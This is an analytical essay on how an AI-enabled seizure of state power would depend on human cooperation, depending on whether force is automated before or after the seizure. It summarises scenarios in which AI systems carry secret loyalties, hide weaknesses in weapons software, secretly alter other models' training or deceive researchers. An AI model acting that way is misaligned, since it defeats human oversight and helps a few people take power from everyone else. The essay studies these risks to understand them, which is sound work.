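# Seizing Power Before or After Automating Force: How the Order Changes an AI Power Grab's Need for Human Cooperation

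## The two orders and the steps of a seizure of power

An AI-enabled power grab is an attempt by one person or a small group to take unlawful control of a state with the help of artificial intelligence. The main obstacle to unlawful seizures of power has long been that they require many people. Someone has to surround the parliament, guard the prisoners, pass on orders at the interior ministry and keep collecting taxes the week after, and any of these people can refuse. Some AI researchers now think this obstacle could shrink. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI systems that companies run internally, contrasts the many human conspirators of a traditional coup with the small group that could organise one using highly advanced AI.

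How much human help the group would still need depends partly on when it automates force. A head of state, a general or the chief of an AI company who wanted control of a country could proceed in either of two orders. In the seize-first order, they would seize power with the existing soldiers, police and officials, then replace them with AI and machines. In the automate-first order, they would gain control of automated force (armed drones, robots and their command software, able to coerce people without human soldiers) before seizing power. Both orders can end with a ruler who hardly needs anyone, but they differ in who gets the chance to refuse along the way, and when.

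Refusal matters because a ruler can be overthrown after losing the support of enforcers, the soldiers, police officers and security officials who carry out the ruler's coercive orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, describes this as a limit on any government. If a government antagonises its security forces too much, or badly harms the part of the population that they come from, they can overthrow it or let others do so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar limit on dictators, whose supporters administer the state and prevent uprisings but can also abandon the leader. In both papers, automation weakens the limit. Until it has done so, there is a transition window in which the person seizing power still needs human cooperation that automation will later replace.

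### Coups, self-coups and private build-ups

The general's route is the military coup. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as any illegal and open bid by the military, or by other elites within the state, to remove the chief executive. Civilians can start a coup, but the army often decides how it ends. In 1962 the Senegalese prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed because he could not win support throughout the military. Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

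In a self-coup, or executive coup, a leader already in office unlawfully seizes power. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, two political scientists who document coups, described it in Asia Times in 2024 as a coup in reverse, in which the incumbent acts illegally against other parts of the regime, such as the courts or parliament, to stay longer or gain power. They do not count a leader who gets the legislature to extend term limits with the courts' approval, even if that harms democracy. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) likewise separates rapid, illegal grabs from slow takeovers by incumbents, and lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Powell and Thyne leave self-coups out of their data because nobody is trying to remove the leader.

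By Chin and Wright's count, about half of ordinary coup attempts succeed, compared with more than four in five self-coups by democratically elected leaders. One plausible reason is that a sitting leader starts with lawful command of the enforcers, many of whom need only keep following orders. But the gap is weak evidence about how hard either kind of seizure is. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) argues that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept and reveals little about the regimes they attack. Sitting leaders presumably also choose when to act, so the same problem applies to self-coups.

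The AI company chief has neither an army nor an office, so the remaining route is a private build-up of force, in which someone outside the state's chain of command assembles their own armed force. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain that this has rarely been a serious threat because building an army takes many people a long time, and a government would notice and stop it. They think that AI able to design and manufacture weapons without human workers could remove both difficulties. The historical success rates offer no guide to such a seizure, because it would fall outside Powell and Thyne's definition, which requires perpetrators from within the state. Powell and Thyne dropped 18 events from earlier datasets because foreign governments or mercenaries had carried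 them out. Forethought calls all of these routes coups, but "seizure of power" is the safer general term, with "coup" kept for action from inside the state.

### Four steps and the people each one needs

Any seizure of power has four steps. Preparation is everything done before the first openly unlawful act, such as recruiting allies, buying equipment and changing who commands what. The seizure is that act and the days in which everyone else decides whether to resist. Consolidation is the longer period in which the new ruler gets ministries, police, courts and the economy to obey. Lasting rule means keeping power despite rivals, popular revolt and threats from the ruler's own followers.

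Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. The Soviet plotters of 1991 deposed Gorbachev for three days and never got past the seizure. The officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005 passed the seven-day test, then held elections and barred members of the military from standing. Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, dismissed parliament in July 2021 and was still in office more than three years later. Some writers worry most about a few people running the world, which goes beyond lasting rule over one state. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so the path from a successful grab to such a world might still be long.

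The table sets out whose cooperation each order needs at each step.

| Step | Seize-first order | Automate-first order |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A circle of officers, party allies and advisers who know at least part of the plan | Engineers, procurement officers, testers, legislators who approve the money, and factory workers, most of whom may know nothing of the plan |
| Seizure | The battalions that move, and commanders elsewhere who stand aside | Commanders of the remaining human units, who stand aside; operators and technicians, if the machines still need them |
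| Consolidation | Police, civil servants, judges and workers, plus the engineers and factory workers who now build the automated force | Police, civil servants and workers wherever machines cannot yet do their jobs |
| Lasting rule | Enforcers and allies until machines replace them, then whoever maintains and directs the machines | Whoever maintains, supplies and directs the machines; possibly nobody, if AI does that work as well |

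"Cooperation" means different things in these cells. Soldiers who occupy a television station know what they are doing. A procurement officer who signs for a batch of patrol robots may think it is an ordinary purchase, and a brigade commander can help a coup by staying in barracks. People who do not know what they are part of have no reason to refuse, so the cooperation listed in the automate-first preparation cell seems easier to get than the cell's length suggests. But the law still works at that stage, so auditors can ask questions, a parliament can cut the budget, and an engineer who becomes suspicious can report it.

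In the seize-first order, the transition window opens with the seizure and lasts through consolidation. By then the ruler may have shut parliament, but everyone knows that the rule is unlawful, and the enforcers the ruler depends on can see the ruler preparing to replace them. In the automate-first order, most of the window falls during preparation. Some of it remains afterwards, because automated force replaces only enforcers. Robots that can clear a square may not be able to run a payroll or keep a port open. Forethought envisages a ruler whom strikes and civil disobedience barely affect, but that ruler has AI workers as well as AI soldiers.

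Some people can choose the order more freely than others. A head of state can attempt a self-coup with the existing police and army, or use the authority of the office to push for military machines that answer to the president. A general has troops but usually has less say over what the state buys. A company chief can hardly seize power before automating force without an ally who commands enforcers.

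### Why soldiers back the side they expect to win

In the seizure row, the units that stand aside matter as much as those that move. Political scientists explain their behaviour as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others do and so chooses by guessing what they will do. Naunihal Singh applied this idea to coups in his book *Seizing Power*. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh argues that plotters succeed when they get others in the military to believe that they will succeed. He rejects the views that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election, which the more popular side wins.

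An example with invented numbers shows why an officer's estimate of a coup's chances can affect his choice more than his politics. Suppose an officer loses 10 if he ends up on the losing side and 1 if he acts against his political sympathies. Let *p* be his estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds. An officer who favours the government expects to lose 10(1 − *p*) + 1 by joining the coup and 10*p* by opposing it, so he joins if *p* is above 0.55. An officer who favours the plotters expects to lose 10(1 − *p*) by joining and 10*p* + 1 by opposing, so he joins if *p* is above 0.45. With the same *p*, the two officers act alike unless *p* is between 0.45 and 0.55.

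That fits what officers told Singh in interviews. According to the review in War on the Rocks, most said that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice; self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers pushed them towards the likely winner. But as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes, nobody on the ground can easily tell who is likely to win while a coup is under way, and a wrong guess is extremely dangerous. Plotters therefore try to look like they are winning. Australian Outlook describes them bluffing senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already joined the coup, so that the rest follow.

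In Capozza's formal model, how much a participant matters depends on arms, command and proximity. Extra numbers add nothing, so a mass mob cannot substitute for a small coup. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models officers who want to join a coup only if others join too, and who know that a regime that has survived earlier attempts is fairly strong. These officers may then hold back however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to hold back, though the model has other possible outcomes. A ruler who seizes power before automating force and survives the first attempt at removal may therefore have some human obedience that does not come from loyalty.

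A machine built to obey one person has no *p*, because it acts on the order whatever the other units do. Human officers who know this will raise their own estimates before any of them has chosen a side. Machines that refuse unlawful orders would have the opposite effect, because every hesitating officer would know that the plotter could not count on the machines.

### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

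The central question about automated force is therefore whom the machines obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways advanced AI raises the risk of a coup, and their terms apply to both orders.

Singular loyalty is an AI system's open obedience to one person or small group above laws and institutions. It can arise without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power buys robots and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. The head of state can make a respectable case for this as lawful commander of the armed forces. It is also hard to specify what a robot should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. Human soldiers face the same difficulty, but a leader has to earn and keep their allegiance.

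Secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden obedience to someone other than its apparent user or owner. A senior executive at a leading AI developer is best placed to arrange it, and could use it much as a general uses command of troops. When the state buys machines run by such systems, it unknowingly helps prepare someone else's seizure of power. Preventing this depends on the testers and auditors who examine the systems before they enter service, and it is uncertain whether they would detect the loyalty. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the deception developers could then train into AI systems was basic and easy to discover, that more advanced systems could hide far more, and that detection methods would improve too.

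Exclusive access means that only a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. Singular and secret loyalty matter most once AI runs key institutions, especially armed forces, but exclusive access already matters before then because it could supply strategy, persuasion, legal analysis or weapons design to someone who commands no robots. It can therefore help as much in the seize-first order as in the automate-first one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* raises the related concern that companies may acquire abilities once typical of states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis, without a state's democratic checks. If several rivals have comparable systems, however, they can keep each other in check. 80,000 Hours lists reasons this might happen, including commercial competition and the chance that laggards catch up quickly.

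Someone who automates first needs some form of control over the machines before openly seizing power. A seize-first ruler can wait until consolidation and then demand that control openly, when fewer institutions are left to object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar stress that all three dangers assume AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025.

### Between the two orders

The two orders are the ends of a range, because force may be only partly automated when someone seizes power. Most plotters would not need a fully automated army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest of the military from intervening, and infers that a partly automated military already poses a serious risk. For example, a president might have a robot guard in the capital and a human army everywhere else. The guard would carry out the seizure,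 but the army's commanders would still have to decide whether to stand aside, as in any coup.

AI may also take over different kinds of work at different times. A ruler could have AI handling records, surveillance and correspondence while humans still control every weapon, and would then depend on soldiers during the seizure. A ruler with drones in the streets but an entirely human civil service would depend on clerks and tax officials during consolidation. A single figure for how automated the state is would hide this difference, and a single figure for force alone would also leave out important differences. If Capozza is right that arms, command and proximity are what matter, a few hundred robots around the ministries and command posts would reduce a plotter's need for human cooperation far more than the same number on a distant border.

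## What the scenarios assume about order

Nobody has yet taken over a state with automated force, so the debate about order rests largely on scenarios, in which researchers invent a sequence of events and ask what would have to be true for it to happen. A scenario is weak evidence that its events are likely, but it shows whose refusal its writers think could stop a takeover, and what they have to assume for the takeover to succeed anyway.

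In most scenarios that involve force, automation comes before the seizure of power. In Forethought's report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe four ways to take power with military AI. Three work only after the state has deployed such systems widely, and the fourth is a rapid, secret build-up. They treat conventional coups and backsliding (a leader's gradual removal of the checks on his or her power) as a separate group that needs no military AI. They do not sort the paths by order, but readers can mostly infer it from the conditions attached to each one. For each path, the table adds the people who could still refuse to cooperate.

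| Path in Forethought's report | What the plotter needs beforehand | Who could still stop it | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Military AI in wide use that obeys one leader | Officials and legislators who decide whom the machines obey | Automate-first |
| Secret loyalties | Military AI in wide use, with a loyalty that nobody has found | Testers, auditors and contractors who examine the systems | Automate-first |
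| Hacking | Military AI in wide use, and cyber capabilities far beyond the defenders' | People who secure the systems, and the few who share the plotter's access | Automate-first |
| Secret build-up | AI that can design and make weapons, and factories for it to run | Anyone who notices in time | Automate-first, outside the regular army |
| Conventional coup or backsliding | No military AI | Soldiers, officials, judges and voters | Seize-first |

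### When the state builds the machines

In the first three paths, the state automates its own army, probably because it fears falling behind a rival, and the plotter takes control of that army rather than raising a force. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a president in conflict with the legislature uses cyber capabilities that only he and a few senior officials have to disable some of the army's AI systems and take over others, and he declares martial law. He needs those officials to keep quiet, but he needs cooperation from hardly anyone else.

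This scenario requires an attack that can reach much of the army at once. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that could happen if a single AI project had designed most military systems and reused the same software. They recommend several independent suppliers mainly as a defence against secret loyalties, but this would also make any one weakness less useful to a plotter.

All three paths also assume that armies will hand a lot of force to machines. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Rose Hadshar for 80,000 Hours in 2026, objected that military procurement is slow, that existing suppliers resist newcomers and that soldiers distrust technology they do not understand. Hadshar replied that the Manhattan Project took only about four or five years. She also said the slowness worried her, because an army that has bought little AI has no practice vetting it and might then have to buy a lot in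 a hurry. This is a good reason to expect careless deployment if deployment is sudden, but it does not show that deployment will be sudden. If deployment stays slow, the automate-first order has a long preparation stage in which auditors, legislators and journalists can still do their jobs.

The secret build-up bypasses the army. In Forethought's illustration, a company automates its own research and then its whole workforce, earns trillions of dollars and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make a fleet of small drones and uses them against military and government leaders. The weapons come late, and only this last step is secret, because the industry that makes them is already enormous and entirely visible. To prevent such an attack, the government would have to challenge the company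 before it could carry one out.

Davidson had defended the general idea in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, citing the longbow at Agincourt and the industrial technology behind the British Empire as cases where new weapons let a small force beat a larger one. He acknowledged that his own claim was new in requiring a group to develop the technology quickly inside one country and use it against that country's government. His examples are of states fighting other states, so they provide little evidence about whether a government would let a rival force grow on its own territory. How fast anyone could build such a force depends on robot costs and production times.

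### Seizing power first, with AI as adviser

The seize-first scenarios keep human enforcers and use AI to influence them. In one Forethought scenario, most of the military takes strategic advice from the same AI system. A group of officers hacks it and uses it to tell everyone at once that their coup already has broad support, then occupies the main government buildings without serious opposition. Soldiers do all the physical work, and AI changes only what they believe about one another, which matters a great deal because a coup is a coordination game. The scenario is weakest in assuming that nearly everyone relies on one AI adviser, since officers who used different systems or called a colleague in another unit might discover that the support did not exist.

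In another scenario, a head of state with exclusive access to AI strategists but no robot army wins landslide elections, uses surveillance and selective prosecution against opponents, stages an emergency and eventually dissolves the legislature. Davidson sounded less sure about this route in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, four months after the report came out. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether a head of state could stage a self-coup with only loyal AI throughout the state or only exclusive access to the best AI. Davidson thought loyal AI would be enough, because the strategy is obvious when robots obey the president, so he doesn't need a brilliant strategist. He said it was "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access alone would be enough.

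Davidson expected a leader with exclusive access to AI to use it to get loyal AI deployed. The AI could advise on how to push openly obedient systems through politically, or on how to make them obey. This is again the automate-first order, and the leader would have to get past everyone who stands in its way. Davidson's alternative was a group of automated factories, perhaps inside a military research project, that produces weapons good enough to win without ever joining the regular forces. He said this depends on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about what superintelligent AI could do. He also expects AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

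A simpler reason to share his doubt is that a perfect adviser can tell a president what to order, but somebody still has to carry out the order. Whether that matters depends on the country. Davidson told AXRP that American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too, so a president would have trouble getting their help with a self-coup. Such a president would gain the most from automating force first. A leader whose police already obey unlawful orders can take power without robots and would want them afterwards to keep it.

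Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very large risk for roughly this reason, since their leaders have already completed half or more of the steps. Those countries are, in effect, already in the transition window of a seize-first order. He admitted that this sometimes felt hopeless to him, but he hoped that other people who still hold some power there might recognise the danger early enough to outmanoeuvre the leader. Forethought's account of what follows a coup assumes the opposite, because in it the ruler can replace even loyal supporters with AI. Supporters who expected that would have a reason to refuse to cooperate while the ruler still needed them, so the seize-first order works best if they don't expect to be replaced or if each expects to be an exception.

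Davidson's self-coup with loyal AI happens gradually. The president benefits from showing as little force as possible, because people are then more likely to keep thinking the government is legitimate. He starts to ignore courts and legislators. When crowds protest, drones disperse them, which human soldiers might have refused to do. Officials who disobey lose their jobs, and AI takes over their work. Filan asked why opponents could not use their own AI to resist. Davidson answered that the government controls the robots, so outsiders cannot install different software on them, and that the arrangement might well be legal. He thinks the US Constitution clearly aims to limit the president's control of the military, but its authors did not provide for a robot army, and he could not be confident that the text rules one out.

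### Whether a loyal tenth would be enough

Filan assumed that a plotter would want nearly all the AI systems to share one loyalty. Davidson told AXRP that 10% could be enough if the other 90% did nothing by default in a constitutional crisis. He had already argued that a tenth of a human army can win if the rest do not know that their colleagues also prefer the old leader. He accepted Filan's objection that a third of an army cannot beat the other two thirds if those two thirds all know they are on the same side.

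Suppose that all units are equally strong, that 10% are loyal to the plotter, and that a share *q* of the remaining 90% reliably resists. The resisters outnumber the loyal units when 0.9*q* is greater than 0.1, so when *q* is above about 11%. If only half of the resisters can reach the capital in time, the threshold doubles to about 22%. A plotter with a tenth of the force therefore avoids being outnumbered only if the great majority of the other units stay out of the fight. The loyal units could still win while outnumbered, because this calculation doesn't include the advantage of moving first and being in the right place.

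Human units hold back because they are unsure of one another, and a broadcast by a respected general could change that within hours. Machines would need a written rule to make them hold back. AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress from April 2025, includes such a rule among its possible safeguards. It suggests that in a constitutional crisis, military AI could either follow its best interpretation of the law or stay out and leave the crisis to the human military.

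The second option protects less as the army automates. Suppose 10% of a force is loyal machines and the rest is a mix of human soldiers and passive machines. To match the loyal machines, one in five human soldiers must resist if half the force is human, half must resist if a fifth is human, and all must resist if a tenth is human. A rule that looks cautious while there are many human soldiers would later guarantee the passivity that Davidson's plotter needs. Machines that followed their best reading of the law would not have this flaw, but Forethought expects people to be reluctant to trust AI with such judgements.

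The 10% argument is stronger for a self-coup than for a seizure by an outsider, although an outsider is more likely to need secret loyalties. When a president and a parliament each claim to be acting lawfully, a machine instructed to stay out of constitutional disputes would stay out. If a company chief's drones attacked the capital, the law would be clear, and the lawful commander could order every other unit to fight them.

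A loyal tenth of an army would at most be enough to seize power, not to keep it. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because of widespread dissatisfaction. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who stop cooperating, but replacing them would be a much bigger undertaking than automating a tenth of an army.

### Loyal AI without a coup

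The most detailed automate-first scenario has no open seizure of power. Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, follows the head of a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By July 2027 AI does most of the company's software research, and the chief executive fears that the government is about to take control away from him. In August he has an AI system without safeguards or monitoring secretly alter the training of the others. A few employees give him the access he lacks because they think he is investigating spies. The company's next AI system is loyal to him and makes its successor loyal to him too.

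The government steps in only then. The president sets up an oversight committee, and the chief executive loses his special access, but by now that no longer matters. Early in 2028 the government merges the American AI projects under OpenBrain. The heads of rival companies are suspicious and insist on testing OpenBrain's AI, but they find nothing. Later that year the AI spreads through the economy, the government and the military. It designs the software for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon misses the weaknesses hidden in it. The AI also manages the chief executive's public image. One of his allies wins the presidential election and makes him an adviser. In time the chief executive makes the decisions, and the president's role becomes ceremonial.

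So loyal AI comes more than a year before automated force, and neither leads to a coup. Kastner writes that the chief executive could probably use the weapons to stage one, but that it would bring turmoil and resistance even with a superintelligence on his side. The weapons remain in reserve. An enormous number of people still cooperate, including the president, the committee, the generals who buy the software and the voters, all acting in their ordinary, lawful roles without knowing whom they are helping.

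The team's estimates of the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI systems do not take over by themselves, and would be higher if they included small groups. These informal guesses cover every route to that outcome, so they are not estimates of how likely Kastner's particular sequence is. His scenario assumes that AI developers can give their systems the goals they intend, but that checking what goals a system has is harder, so nobody catches the plot. It also assumes that one company and one country have a commanding lead, and that the head of that company wants power badly enough to seize it.

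The first two assumptions are in tension, as Kastner admits, because it is hard to see how developers could be sure of instilling a goal that they cannot check. The chief executive has the same problem, since an AI that serves him and an AI that is using him would look the same from outside. Kastner hopes this might deter some people. Filan similarly suggested on AXRP that a company head with a comfortable life might not accept even a one in twenty chance that the AI had aims of its own. Davidson was not convinced. He said that a company already willing to sell the system has accepted much of that risk, but agreed that a plotter would probably have to push the AI into the military faster than a cautious company would.

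Davidson has other doubts about the company route. A hidden loyalty might come to light years later, when someone invents a better test and tries it on an old system, whereas a president can openly demand loyal machines and call the demand lawful. He also expects hundreds of specialised AI systems, rather than one general system, to run the weapons. These systems would interact in complicated ways, contractors and military security staff would check them, and he does not know whether a company could keep control of all that. In Kastner's story, the Pentagon checks the systems and finds nothing wrong.

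The assumption of a single leading company now looks the least realistic. Kastner's company is three to six months ahead of its American rivals, and he accepts that one group would find it harder to act alone if several were close together. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and it gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind. With three comparable systems, the tests that rival company heads insist on in Kastner's scenario would be more likely to find something. Kastner thinks a government that took the danger seriously could prevent this kind of takeover, and more easily than it could prevent AI from developing bad goals by accident. He suggests early transparency rules and tamper-proof oversight of everyone who works at the AI companies.

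### A committee in control of the machines

In AI 2027, whose timeline Kastner borrows, power becomes concentrated without anyone planning it. In one of its two endings, researchers discover that OpenBrain's best AI system is deceiving them and shut it down. The president then uses emergency economic powers to sell OpenBrain most of the computing capacity of five trailing companies, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. A committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, takes control of the AI. By the middle of 2028 the country has a robot army, smaller than its human army but far more advanced.

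Some members of the committee think about seizing power. Scruples hold some of them back, while others fear that their allies would lose their nerve and betray them, or that the AI would. Every member must agree to any change in the AI's instructions and can read the logs of what the others ask it to do, so nobody can plot with its help in private. When an election comes, the committee gives both parties the same AI advice, partly out of principle and partly because any member could go to the press.

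In this scenario, the state lawfully automates its force before any seizure of power, and the power to refuse that a whole army used to share passes to a committee of ten to twenty people. The paper argues that this arrangement can't last. The committee must eventually either hand control to elected institutions or use the AI to end democracy, and the paper treats both outcomes as plausible. A split in the committee would help Congress, because no faction could then use all the AI systems against it. If the committee united, or one faction expelled the others, Congress could do little.

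The scenario is presented as a forecast, not a recommended plan, and it describes its own technical assumptions as optimistic. Its main gap for the question of order is that the human army hardly appears. Hard power passes to the committee once the machines are stronger than the soldiers, a much higher threshold than Davidson's loyal tenth. Until the machines reach it, generals and troops could still have views about who commands them, and the scenario does not cover how they act on those views.

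### Power without a seizure

Hadshar takes the idea of a quiet takeover further. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said she is very concerned about power grabs but that robot armies are not central to what she expects. She imagines companies and governments with large AI workforces turning public opinion against opponents and making deals that give others what they want in return for being left alone. In her picture of the United States, elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Few people have jobs, so candidates compete to offer the best state benefits, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few very wealthy people decide foreign policy and investment.

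This scenario fits neither order, because nobody seizes power and no soldier has to choose a side. People lose their power to refuse because AI does their work, so a strike is no longer a threat. Hadshar adds that governments may care less about citizens whose taxes they no longer need, as happens in some countries that depend on oil revenue. She put oil's share of state revenue at roughly 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway's democracy may have survived because it was strong before the oil money arrived, or because the share never got high enough to threaten it. If the second explanation is right, democracy could be at risk in a country that drew nearly all its revenue from AI, however good its institutions were.

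Qureshi doubted that people would give up rights they had fought for, and pointed out that retired and unemployed people can vote although they produce nothing. Hadshar agreed that countries like the United States probably would not abolish the vote, but thought it could stop affecting the decisions that matter. She also doubted that belief in equal political rights would protect people reliably, because most of the world's people do not live in democracies and AI could change what people believe very quickly. Qureshi suggested that the government could share out the new wealth. Hadshar expected some redistribution, but people who live on state payments cannot withhold anything from the state.

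She and Davidson disagree mainly about emphasis. Both think wealth and public understanding matter, but she gives them more weight relative to outright power grabs than he does. She also expects the dangers to combine. Her route is so gradual that soldiers and officials may never recognise anything to refuse. But it needs voters to stay content and badly informed for years, and rival companies and politicians to keep accepting the deals. If voters did elect someone who meant to take the companies' power away, the people behind the scenes would have to give in or use force. Using force would require either police and soldiers willing to act against an elected government, or machines that had already replaced them.

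## Models of a ruler's dependence on enforcers

Police and soldiers who are willing to act against an elected government usually expect something in return, and economists and political scientists have built formal models of what a ruler must give them. None of these models includes machines that could do the enforcers' work, but each includes a quantity that such machines would change, such as the number of supporters a ruler needs or the cost of replacing one.

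### The size of the winning coalition

Egorov and Sonin (2024) describe building a coalition of supporters as the key to an autocrat's survival. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003) sets out selectorate theory, which explains how the size of that coalition affects its loyalty. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. A ruler can afford to buy the support of a small coalition with private favours, but favours for every member of a large one cost too much, so the ruler does better to provide things that benefit everyone, such as roads and courts.

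Members of a small coalition also have less reason to desert. A deserter can help a challenger win, but the challenger may later replace the coalition's members with other people. If the coalition has 1,000 members from a selectorate of 100,000, a deserter has about a 1% chance of a lasting place under the new ruler, so staying with a disappointing ruler who keeps his supporters is still the better choice.

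A ruler who plans to automate will not keep his whole coalition. Even so, if the coalition is 1% of the selectorate, a colonel who expects a 10% chance of keeping his place after automation does better by staying, because he would have only a 1% chance of a place under a challenger. If the coalition were half the selectorate, his chance under a challenger would be 50%, and he should desert. This suggests that a ruler with a small coalition and many possible recruits can be more open about automating than one who depends on a broad coalition. A challenger who convincingly promised to keep the existing officers and scrap the robots would raise the colonel's chances from deserting.

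### Arming people who could overthrow the ruler

Even a ruler with a small coalition has to arm part of it. The political scientist Milan Svolik points out in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (2012) that the resources that let soldiers crush a regime's opponents also let them turn on the regime. Police and internal security agencies handle everyday repression, but they do not have the people or equipment to put down an uprising of tens of thousands, so the army is the last resort. In the model in Svolik's *Contracting on Violence* (2013), the army uses this position to demand more from the ruler.

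Svolik finds three kinds of relationship, depending on how indispensable the army is. Where the ruler hardly needs soldiers against his own people, or accepts the risk of doing without them, he keeps full political control. Tunisia's presidents Bourguiba and Ben Ali did this by keeping the army small, badly equipped and out of politics. But when protests overwhelmed Ben Ali's security services, the army chief refused to help, and Ben Ali fled in January 2011. Where the ruler depends heavily on the army, it can dictate terms. When a Cuban president vetoed a bill in 1936 that would have given the army a larger role in rural schools, the army chief, Fulgencio Batista, had Congress impeach him. Between these extremes, each side tests how far it can push the other, and a misjudgement can end in a coup.

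Machines able to clear a square would have let Ben Ali keep his control over the army without leaving him vulnerable to mass protests. A ruler whose army dictates terms would find it harder to reach that position, because as machines made the army less indispensable, he would pass through the middle range, where Svolik expects military takeovers. Even with the machines in place, the few people able to maintain or redirect them could make demands of their own. *Preventive Repression*, a 2018 article, describes a similar problem with security agencies, whose agents can use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense.

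In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that this reasoning leaves out what happens after a coup. Whatever threatened the old ruler, such as a rebellion or a hostile neighbour, also threatens the new one. The officers who overthrew Mali's president in 2012 still had to deal with the Tuareg rebellion he had been fighting. A general considering a coup must therefore expect both to overthrow the ruler and to defeat any threat the ruler faced.

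In their model, the ruler chooses a general and decides how strong an army to give him. The general then decides whether to stay loyal, and afterwards the outside threat arrives. Let *A* be the army's strength and *X* the strength of the threat, both measured against the ruler's own guard, which has strength 1. The general's benefit from the existing order is *b*, on a scale from 0 (dead or in prison) to 1 (ruling the country himself), and attempting a coup costs him *c*. His expected payoffs are:

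- if he stays loyal: *b* × *A*/(*A* + *X*)
- if he attempts a coup: *A*/(*A* + 1) × *A*/(*A* + *X*) − *c*

With the values McMahon and Slantchev use in their plots (*b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.3), a general with an army of strength 4 who faces a threat of strength 4 gets 0.125 from loyalty and 0.1 from a coup, so he stays loyal. If the threat is only 1, he gets 0.2 from loyalty and 0.34 from a coup. A serious threat therefore makes the army safer for the ruler. They show that a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always choose a general and an army that will not attempt a coup, though the army may then be too weak for the threat. Coups occur in the model only when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does and the ruler has armed him for a larger threat than exists.

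Automation would change two numbers in these formulas. A general who expects the ruler to replace him has a lower *b*. If *b* falls to 0.1, loyalty against the threat of strength 4 is worth 0.05, less than the coup's 0.1, and the general turns on the ruler even though the outside threat has not changed. The ruler's guard may also grow as robots join it. With *c* still at 0.3, even a general who expects nothing from loyalty would give up on a coup once the guard's strength reached about 2.7, or two thirds of the army's. The ruler would be in most danger between when the general learned of the plan and when the guard reached that size. McMahon and Slantchev do not consider this case, and the result is very sensitive to the cost of a coup. With *c* at 0.1, the guard would have to be four times as strong as the army.

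Soldiers can also defect without staging a coup, by failing to defend the ruler against an uprising. Paine emphasises this risk in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, arguing that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little reason to save the ruler. An army that expects its ruler to replace it with machines has even less reason to do so, since the next government might keep it.

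### Promises to keep the enforcers on

Roger Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) examines when enforcers should believe a ruler who promises them a comfortable future in return for their support. In his model, a ruler collects an income and needs captains to fight off challengers, who arrive at random at a constant average rate of *λ* per period. The ruler wins each battle with probability *p*. Fighting costs a captain *c*, and he earns his wage only while the ruler stays in power. The lowest wage that will persuade him to fight is *c*(*δ* + *λ*)/*p*, where *δ* is the rate at which he discounts future pay.

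Myerson's numerical example has *c* = 5, *δ* = 0.05 and *λ* = 0.2. The ruler and his challengers each have 30 captains, so *p* is one half and the wage is 2.5. The ruler pays his captains 75 of his income of 90 each period. After a victory, he is tempted to pay nobody and keep all 90 until the next challenger arrives and defeats him. Cheating is worth 360 to him, while keeping his word is worth 100. Captains who foresee this will not fight for him.

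Myerson's solution is a court, where the captains learn how the ruler treats each of them and can depose him at once if he cheats one of them. Accepting this check makes the ruler stronger, because people will fight for a ruler they can punish. The unexplained absence of one courtier can alert the others. Replacing the first unit of an army with robots would presumably alert the rest of the army in the same way.

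Myerson notes in passing that an absolute ruler who could "costlessly replace any captain" would have no reason to pay any of them. Automation would bring a ruler close to that position. In the example, a ruler with free machines that won half their battles, as the captains do, could expect 600 instead of 100 because he would keep the captains' wages. Real machines cost money, but he would still be better off if they cost him less than 500. The court also could not hold him to his promise, since it would no longer have the strength to remove him.

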